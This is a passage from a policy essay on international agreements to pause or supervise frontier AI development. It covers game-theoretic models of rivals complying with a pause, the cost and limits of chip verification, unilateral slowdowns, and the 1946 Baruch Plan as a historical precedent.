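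Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily pass both tests, because researchers would find the easiest improvements first. As a made-up example, suppose the gain starts at 2 points a year and falls to 0.3 after a decade. At that point, someone who counts only living people should want to restart, while someone who gives great weight to future generations should want to keep waiting.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only living people, supports a delay of a few years at most. He puts the average person's annual risk of death at 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. But Carlsmith criticises advocates who would halt development over a risk of 1 percent, or who would restart only with something like a formal proof of safety. Very high standards can do harm because waiting has dangers too.

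Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within a country, and more so about agreements between countries. He sees political will as the main obstacle, but he thinks people judge the chances too much by today's politics and forget how AI itself may change that politics. He borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows how much effort states can make against an enemy, but a halt would require rivals to make such an effort together.

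The United States or China might use rewards, sanctions or threats of sabotage to get the other to accept limits it would not accept freely. Some international restraint is therefore more likely than a purely voluntary deal. Carlsmith warns that more forceful methods bring a greater risk of war.

Carlsmith also doubts that a halt could last for decades. Governments can track chips, but better algorithms let a hidden project do more with the chips it has. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years.

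That is much less than the decade or more that Alexander reports for a project with 1.5 percent of the chips, but the two figures measure different things. Carlsmith estimates the time needed to match a paused leader if algorithms keep improving at their past rate, while Alexander reports the time needed to reach a decisive advantage. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, unless AI took over the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could prevent disaster for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He thinks those would be the most valuable years for safety research anyway.

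He thinks international restraint deserves serious effort, and that the decision to pursue it should depend on the value of extra work rather than the chance of success. He disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for a ban, because he thinks that research matters in many plausible futures, with or without an agreement.

### Shutdown or supervised advance?

MIRI's draft and Plan A both start by putting AI chips where others can inspect them. MIRI's draft then calls for a shutdown, in which nobody trains more capable models until everyone is confident that it is safe, which may take decades. Plan A calls for a supervised advance, in which development continues in approved steps and people use the improved models to study safety.

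Supporters of a shutdown say it isn't much harder to get than a more limited agreement. If two rival governments are frightened enough to open their data centres to each other, they may be frightened enough to accept a shutdown. A ban on large training runs is also a simple rule, because inspectors can see that a run is too big without deciding whether the model is safe.

A supervised advance depends on making that decision repeatedly. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubts that the head of an international laboratory could keep refusing proposals for decades while researchers promised a cure for cancer. It notes that the operators at Chernobyl had failed three times to complete their safety test before the disaster, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger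 after three delays. In both cases, people found another postponement embarrassing. But the cases were picked because they ended badly, so they don't show how often managers postpone a fourth time and nothing goes wrong.

Carlsmith adds that an international regulator would find it harder to protect secrets. A national regulator can read a company's confidential safety case and keep it from competitors, but an international one would employ people from rival states. If the United States had to reveal its methods to get a new model approved, it would expect China to learn them, and it might suspect that a hidden Chinese project was using them. The two countries could share everything, as Plan A proposes, but then the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms.

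The case for the supervised advance is that it asks leaders to give up less than a long halt would, because they would keep getting new medicines and economic growth. Many leaders are old enough that they would die before a thirty-year halt ended, and some may hope that AI will extend their lives. A long halt also has to survive elections and changes of leader. If it collapsed after fifteen years, the race would resume with better algorithms, and if the ban had also stopped most safety research, there would have been little progress on safety in the meantime. Carlsmith suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a halt with no serious plan for restarting, although he grants that its simplicity might help.

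A shutdown does look easier to check for chips, but not for research, because MIRI's draft bans whole lines of research and requires monitoring the people who could do it. Which plan is easier to agree on depends mostly on how long leaders expect a shutdown to last, and even Plan A includes a short one. Someone who works on chip inspection doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both plans need inspectors.

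### Does calling it impossible make it so?

Mowshowitz answers the claim that Plan A will never happen with "Not with that attitude." In AI Impacts' older essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace complained that people who took the danger seriously had dismissed slowing down with hardly any thought, and that they could imagine building a machine that remakes the world but not persuading enough people to wait.

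Carlsmith explains how such pessimism could come true. He compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other joins in. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back, in which case they also share influence over what follows.

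To see when pessimism matters, suppose a country values a world that it leads at 100, a shared one at 75, a world its rival leads at 50 and extinction at zero. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Its expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than about 46 percent likely to hold back. If public pessimism lowers that estimate from 50 to 40 percent, the pessimism has caused the race. Lowering the estimate from 10 to 5 percent changes nothing, because the country would have raced anyway.

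Now suppose the country sees no value in a world its rival leads, and values a shared one at 50. Holding back together is then worth 45, less than the 50 it gets from rushing alone. It will rush whatever it expects the rival to do, so optimism about the rival won't help. Carlsmith notes that optimism also won't help with a leader who doesn't believe in the danger. So the claim is true only of governments that fear the technology, can live with sharing power, and are close to undecided about what their rival will do. It is unknown whether Washington and Beijing meet these conditions.

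Bloggers and researchers have less influence than governments, but their pessimism can still discourage people from working on inspection or persuade officials abroad that the other side would never sign. That is a reason to take care, but not to exaggerate the odds of an agreement. A government can say both that it expects its rival to refuse and that it will stop if the rival stops and allows inspections.

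### Does the work pay off without an agreement?

Some work toward an international agreement is useful even if the agreement fails. Carlsmith argues that even limited or temporary restraint can help, and so can rules within a single country. Technology that locates chips can help enforce export controls, and a regulator can use better tests of dangerous abilities whether or not another country adopts them. Lobbying for a particular treaty clause is much less useful if the treaty fails.

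Work towards a treaty is easier to justify if someone would pay for it even knowing that a treaty was impossible. Suppose a $10 million programme on chip inspection would be worth $4 million to export control officials regardless. The chance of a treaty then has to justify only the other $6 million. But a funder who cares only about export controls could probably get the same benefit for less by funding work on them directly.

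Failure can also do harm. If one government makes an offer and the other refuses, each may become more suspicious of the other. A short pause may let chips and ideas accumulate, so that progress is unusually fast once the pause ends. Carlsmith worries that society would then have little time to adapt.

### How trying could do harm

Concentrated power is the harm that concerns Carlsmith most. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of this objection. It warned that restrictions could leave powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it, and that large gaps in power have led to violence and subservience.

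Carlsmith is less worried about regulation within a country than between rival countries. Within a country, a body could approve AI models without owning them, just as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries may have no neutral body that both would trust. Pressure then grows for a single joint project, or for one dominant country to enforce the rules with AI-powered military force. He suggests splitting oversight between independent bodies and setting expiry dates on their powers. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power, so it isn't obvious which path is worse.

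Some people also fear that enforcement would require a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another Astral Codex Ten post, replies that inspectors could ignore ordinary computers. The largest successful training run spread across different sites reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. This is a good answer about chips, but it doesn't cover a ban on research, which would require inspectors to watch people. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much scarier than chip monitoring.

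A halt could also help authoritarian governments catch up with democracies that are ahead. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He rejects the idea that only the risk of losing control of AI matters, though he doesn't try to say how the two risks compare.

A bad rule can cause backlash just as a clumsy campaign can. Carlsmith worries that poorly executed restraint could polarise people without making anyone safer.

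A weak treaty could get in the way of a stronger one, because leaders could point to a common testing standard and say they had dealt with the problem. Suppose such a standard cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but makes a halt less likely, and a halt would cut the risk by 45 points. The standard does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 4.4 points. If the chance of a halt was only 3 percent to begin with, the standard is worth having even if it rules out a halt completely. If the chance was 30 percent, the standard could lower it enough to do net harm. Small agreements may also build trust and make a halt more likely, in which case there is no conflict.

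The last drawback of an agreement is that people would miss the benefits of more advanced AI in the meantime. If it would have prevented 1 percent of the world's deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Alexander calls holding back technology "historically one of the worst possible bets", and he supports Plan A partly because he thinks it would still bring a cure for cancer by 2035. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and allow specialised systems, which would save some of the benefits. But even if the agreement was right, some people could die of diseases that a banned model would have cured.

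## Models of agreements between rivals, and the price of checking compliance

Pressing governments to sign an AI treaty is of little use unless they would then comply with it. Since the early 1960s, arms control theorists have studied what makes rivals keep agreements, and a recent model uses their ideas to estimate how long a pause in AI development could last.

### Cooperation between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Rival countries may both want to avoid a war that neither intends, or to spend less on preparing for one. Because arms control assumes distrust, the distrust between Washington and Beijing doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. A sceptic has to show that they wouldn't both gain from it, or that they couldn't tell when the other side was breaking it.

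Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma explains why rivals often fail to cooperate even when both would gain. A country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe, the neighbour arms in response, and both end up worse off. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders can't tell which of the two a country is preparing for. The second condition applies to AI, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a dangerous model.

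Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the dilemma with numerical payoffs. Two countries, a leader and a follower, can each pause AI development or continue it. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, in arbitrary units.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

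Each country gets a higher payoff from advancing, whatever its rival does: 3.2 against 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 against 0.6 if it doesn't. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. A country that is confident of its rival's restraint does best to cheat here, whereas in Carlsmith's stag hunt it did best to hold back too. Reassurance therefore won't help much unless each side also has a good chance of catching the other cheating.

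No police force can make a state comply with a treaty. In his 2003 work on environmental treaties, Scott Barrett argues that they succeed when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their own terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each party. A pause on AI would likewise have to make each state better off joining than staying out, and better off complying than cheating. Each state would also have to be better off responding to the other side's cheating than ignoring it, because otherwise a cheat would expect no response.

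### How much openness a country can bear

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a party to attack. For example, an inspector who can count missiles may also learn where they are.

Suppose inspectors need 60 units of openness to catch a cheat, and a country feels safe with up to 70. Negotiators can then agree on any level from 60 to 70. If the country feels safe only up to 50, no level of openness is both enough to catch cheating and safe for the country, however much both governments want the deal. Coe and Vaynman think rivals are often in this second situation.

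Data centres raise the same problem. An inspector who checks what the chips are doing might see military work or a company's best algorithms, and a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack.

Better technology can reduce the openness that inspectors need. Seismometers, for example, can detect an underground nuclear test from abroad without showing what else a country has built. If an equivalent for data centres brought the 60 units down to 45, an agreement would become possible even if the two governments trusted each other no more than before. A reduction to 55 would not yet make one possible, despite the money spent.

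### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has already worked out. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to pick up.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 10 units of capability, and the follower gains 1.66 units a month, 1.32 from diffusion and 0.34 from its own research. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But by the time the gap has halved, diffusion brings in only 0.66 units a month, and near the end almost nothing. The follower actually needs 12 months. In general:

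catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.132 in this example), and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts (3.9). Gan's full model, in which AI also speeds up research, gives the same 12 months, with 81 percent of the follower's early progress coming from diffusion.

Now suppose both countries pause but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Extra chips have diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has twice its initial research capacity and needs 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12. After two years, it needs 5.7 months.

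The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, restarting takes no time. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later it would detect cheating only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to catch it. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if it complies and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and both are back in the race with payoffs of 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. If the window for discovering the cheating in time is 12 months, inspectors can provide that chance even if they would take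 31 months on average to discover it. A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more.

Each government gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month it would detect a cheat, and assumes each unit costs 27. A government would therefore buy at most 0.056 detections a month, or one every 18 months, which is enough only while the response window is at least 6.9 months.

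| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detections a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay the inspectors. Their preference changes at month 18.9, even though the leader's advantage is the same size as at the start.

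### What extra effort buys

Gan calls cooperation supportable when each government's best choice is to sign and comply as long as the other does the same. The table shows how the last date at which cooperation is supportable moves when one thing changes.

| Change | Supportable until |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
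| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Under matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors check. This makes the pause safer, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, so both governments will pay more to protect it. They can then manage with a response window of 5.4 months. Inspecting the safety work adds to the cost of monitoring, but the extension remains viable unless the increase exceeds 27 percent.

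At half the monitoring cost, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and from month 31.8 on, a cheat no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends and both sides restart.

These dates provide a rare worked example of how effort can change feasibility. If safety researchers need two years, the pause in the main example ends about five months too early, so the agreement isn't feasible by the standard used here. A programme that halved the cost of monitoring would make a two-year pause possible, and so would a clause on matched safety research. The programme would need engineers, while the clause would mainly need negotiators.

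In this model, no agreement can start if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit, so the effect of effort has a threshold and isn't smooth as the S-curve suggests. If the cost is 54, cutting it to 48 achieves nothing, cutting it to 46 makes an agreement possible for a few weeks, and cutting it to 27 makes one possible for a year and a half. Someone who judged the programme halfway through could easily conclude that it had failed.

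An agreement that both governments could sustain may never happen. Racing is also stable in the model, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat.

### How much rests on the inputs

Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the main ones. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of what follows at 4, and expects half of that control. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction.

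Those risks are lower than the ones in the AI Futures Project scenario that supplies much of the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, against 2.3 percent for a three-year pause. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement is then supportable only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month result therefore depends on governments fearing AI enough to want a pause but still being willing to race to punish cheating.

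The follower in the main example is also weak, since its own research achieves only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. Gan also models a follower whose own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed, which takes about 18 percent of the leader's computing power under the model's square-root rule. In that case, the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects 4.6 million AI chips for China and 14.3 million for the United States. American chips are better, so the gap in computing power is wider than three to one, but China still looks closer to the strong follower than to the weak one. Lowering the price of monitoring matters most when the two sides are close. At half the price, even a rival with as much computing power as the leader could start an agreement, provided it was still six months behind.

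The model is also relevant to Astral Codex Ten's argument that being behind gives China a reason to sign. In Gan's model, a pause freezes the balance of power. If the leader expects 60 percent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less from the pause and more from cheating, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. This supports Friedman's point that Beijing would see a deal preserving the American lead as containment. Plan A avoids this problem only because it offers China a tie with the United States.

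Some of Gan's assumptions make an agreement look harder than it is. Gan counts the follower as winning once it passes the paused leader. But in the main example, the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the first day. Gan also assumes that the cheat runs its entire research programme in secret, with a growing stock of chips. If inspectors watched nearly all of a country's chips, it could cheat only with the chips it had hidden. Under Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's computing power would need 21 months to close a six-month lead. If inspectors also watched the chip factories, the hidden stock would hardly grow, and the response window would shrink much more slowly.

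Monitoring chips doesn't help if a country openly breaks the agreement and uses all of them. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that the plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that stay off dangerous research only as long as the rules hold. He would rather limit the chips and let the software improve. The reply in the comments is that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. Both points seem right. Negotiators would have to decide whether they fear an open breakout, which more chips would speed up, more than a secret one, which better algorithms would make more dangerous.

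Deterrence may also be too low a standard. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To limit that chance to 10 percent, a government would need 0.19 detections a month even on the first day, more than three times what either side is willing to pay for.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. It leaves out the danger of letting a rival inspect, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman raise. If a government minded the exposure as much as the expense, the burden of monitoring would be twice what the model counts, and no agreement could start.

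### If one country goes first

In the same model, a leader that halts alone for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If both countries pause for those 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, which is hardly better. The agreement helps by allowing a longer pause, because a leader on its own has to restart after a year or let the follower overtake it. A joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7 percent.

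These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 percent with the one-sided pause and 79 percent with the two-year joint pause. The leader also has to use the time well. If it spends the year serving customers and does no safety research, the risk falls only to 71 percent.

A badly designed domestic rule can increase risk. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable. The follower then draws level, and two dangerous programmes run side by side. In Gan's simulation, this raises the risk from 80 to 97 percent. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period do much better.

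Kokotajlo has moved towards the view that the United States should go first. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that it should regulate at home, see what China does, and then invite China to match. He credits this change to Richard Ngo, who had criticised the plan for starting from the international deal. Kokotajlo thinks the original framing meant conceding that Americans won't regulate AI unless China does, when much of the American public already wants regulation.

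He tentatively suggests that AI companies spend 80 percent of their computing power on customers and 20 percent on research and training, instead of the current split of roughly half and half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Gan's model gives a similar figure, about 37 percent, for a cut in the research share from 50 to 20 percent. In the model, the follower could overtake the leader only if the leader's research share fell below 1 percent.

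Kokotajlo expects China to gain little ground, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American work. They copy public ideas and train their systems on the output of American ones. He also assumes Chinese intelligence has infiltrated all the American companies. So slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow China's.

Gan's figures fit this well, but they aren't independent support, because the 81 percent share for diffusion follows from estimates of China's lag and catch-up time that Gan took from Kokotajlo's organisation. If China could keep its present speed without copying, it would catch up with a leader that had halted in 6 months instead of 12.

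Going first also uses up part of the lead that a later agreement depends on. One of Gan's better domestic rules gives 5 percent of computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety. It cuts the risk to 41 percent, but at one point a halted leader would have only 4.5 months before the follower caught up. In the main example, an agreement needs a lead of 6.9 months to work. A country that slowed down alone for long enough could therefore end up with too small a lead for the treaty it wanted.

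Better security helps with this and doesn't require another country's agreement. Halving the rate at which American methods reach the follower adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. On balance, Kokotajlo's revised order looks right for a modest slowdown that starts soon, especially if the companies stop leaking their methods, but it would be a bad basis for a long halt in the hope that China follows.

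### What inspectors could do now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart for MIRI, concludes that many agreements can probably be verified even at short notice, although the vast majority of the methods it describes need years of research first. Both can be true because access can often substitute for technology.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips, install cameras and make sure that none are removed. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. This requires no new hardware, but a government would have to admit foreign inspectors.

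Newer methods of checking compliance would reveal less. A chip could show roughly where it is by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay indicates its distance from each server. But a state could fake the location if it extracted the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Engineers could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other and send text to customers, but couldn't send other groups the much larger streams of data that a big training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology.

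Another approach is to check the work itself. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a small part of it to see if the results match. This needs a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by MIRI, proposes putting recording devices on the network. The operator commits to the records in advance, and inspectors examine a random sample on machines with no outside connection, so they can check the declared work without taking away the operator's secrets.

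In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks, including functions built into the chips, taps on the network and sensors that measure power use. A cheater would have to defeat all six. The researchers expect that states will eventually be able to carry out these checks, a more cautious forecast than Plan A's timetable.

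### Plan A's price, and the doubts about it

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. He discloses that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

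These costs are tiny compared with the burden of monitoring in Gan's model, which takes up 57 percent of each country's gain from cooperation on the first day. If Plan A's estimate is even roughly right, the expense is unlikely to prevent an agreement. The main drawback of monitoring would be what it exposes, so engineers would help more by making inspections reveal less than by making them cheaper.

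The estimate of hidden chips is less solid. A reader quotes the plan's supplement as saying that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. The estimate depends on China starting only a year before the deal and the United States carrying out its side competently. In a post on further research, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

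Kokotajlo has a good answer to people who think a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly. If a project with 1 percent of the chips could do it in two years, today's leading companies could do it in a few months, so anyone who believes this should be more worried about having no agreement. But this argument doesn't make the agreement easier to enforce.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might sign a deal and cheat even if its secret project had little chance of winning, because the deal would slow the United States down. But China would also get that slowdown by complying, and cheating could end it if the United States found out. The objection is stronger against a deal that the United States would be reluctant to abandon.

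In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher says big data centres should be easy to find, since a single H100 uses about as much electricity as a home. He thinks making sure nobody has smaller ones is much harder, and he and Thiergart warn in a survey that cheats could link sites of about 5,000 chips into one large training run. He describes work on monitoring chip use as early-stage research. He is more confident about new chips, because he thinks about three factories make the crucial part.

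Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved questions about how the network devices would copy the light signals between chips, such as whether the signal needs amplifying after a splitter divides it. Nobody has yet shown that factories could make enough of these devices in time. Cankaya wants a working demonstration, beginning with equipment that limits existing chips to running finished models.

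The choice of rules also matters. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, won't stop secret development. Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule could therefore work well inside the United States but poorly in a treaty. Rules about a model's inner workings are even harder to check. The United Nations brief says that current techniques can't reliably verify these to another party, so inspectors could confirm that a training run was small but not that its result was safe.

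### Which gaps money could close

More money would help with the engineering. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a verification consortium with industry, which would set up shared testing hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and prizes funded by philanthropists. These projects would test the splitters, harden the chips and show whether the costs in Plan A are realistic.

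Spending on research can also make some political decisions easier. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research lowers both the cost of inspection and the security worries it raises. If inspectors can check a data centre without seeing its secrets, it is easier for a president to let them in. Harack still expects detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons to remain very difficult, because the political barriers are severe.

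Solving chip smuggling takes a policy decision more than new technology. Kokotajlo points out that if chips enter China illegally, the Chinese government may not know where they are. Even if Beijing wanted a deal, it might then be unable to prove that it was complying, and Washington would assume that it was hiding the chips. He favors either enforcing the American export controls or repealing them. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls also keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to be brought into an agreement.

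A ban on research may be impossible to verify with any device, because the evidence is in people's heads and on ordinary computers. Scher calls verifying such a ban one of the weak points of his own team's plan. Only governments willing to enforce the ban at home could fix this weakness.

Inspectors can report a hidden data centre, but responding takes political will, whether a government restarts its own programme, imposes sanctions or shuts the site down by force. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders might not carry out Plan A's last resort, destroying each other's new data centres, if AI had become a large part of the economy and the danger looked uncertain.

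## Historical cases: agreements that looked unlikely, and how they fared

Cheap inspections are no use if leaders won't sign or enforce an agreement, and we can't determine from a model whether they would. We can learn something from governments' past attempts to control dangerous technologies, some of which well-informed people thought unlikely to succeed.

### The Baruch Plan (1946)

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer began as a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed for the State Department in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, calls the report the most detailed American proposal of the time. Under the proposal, a United Nations Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant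 that could make material for bombs. It would spread those plants among countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed. Plan A's data centres on foreign soil serve a similar purpose.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan, and soon regretted it. Acheson's committee had left out penalties because it didn't want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Baruch insisted on penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that violators should face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. He was worried about what we would now call a short response window, since a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have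 a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

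Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviets weren't building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe struggle to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described.

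Some officials foresaw the failure. In April, before Baruch's speech, the American ambassador in Moscow gave his view of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that the Soviets would dislike anything short of full technical data without supervision. They might accept something more reasonable if their national interest compelled them to, but he couldn't see what would, since they probably expected to have their own bomb eventually. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that it was unwise to bring up enforcement so early.

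At the end of December the commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Moscow was clearly going to veto them in the Security Council. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

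### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he refused to have foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials saw no need for a deal because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with an automobile. (Two of the government's own science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years.)

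Papers from Stalin's archive make the Soviet side look a little more flexible. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1946 cable in which Stalin's foreign minister, Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later. But Molotov was responding to American criticism that the Soviet plan had no inspections, and Stalin could look reasonable in New York while his scientists kept working on nuclear weapons. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

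*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a reprint of a 1996 essay by James Chace, is more hopeful. It argues that an agreement would have been quite possible if Washington had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the war secretary, which relied on cooperation between the two powers. A friendlier offer would have been harder to refuse in public, but it wouldn't have changed what Stalin wanted, and Zaidi and Dafoe's argument is more convincing.

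They list some things that might have made a difference, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two countries being equal in power. No campaign for the plan could have arranged either. A campaign might have brought about better policymaking, but that probably wouldn't have been enough. The Baruch Plan therefore looks like a case where the chance of agreement was low and extra effort could barely have changed it.

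Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history formally offered to hand it over. They attribute the offer partly to the bomb itself and partly to a terrible war that had made people open to radical ideas. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the result, so the way officials thought and argued is better evidence than the outcome.

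In 1949, after the Baruch Plan had failed, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan. Truman didn't take that advice, but the proposal shows how a generous offer can become an excuse for war.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)

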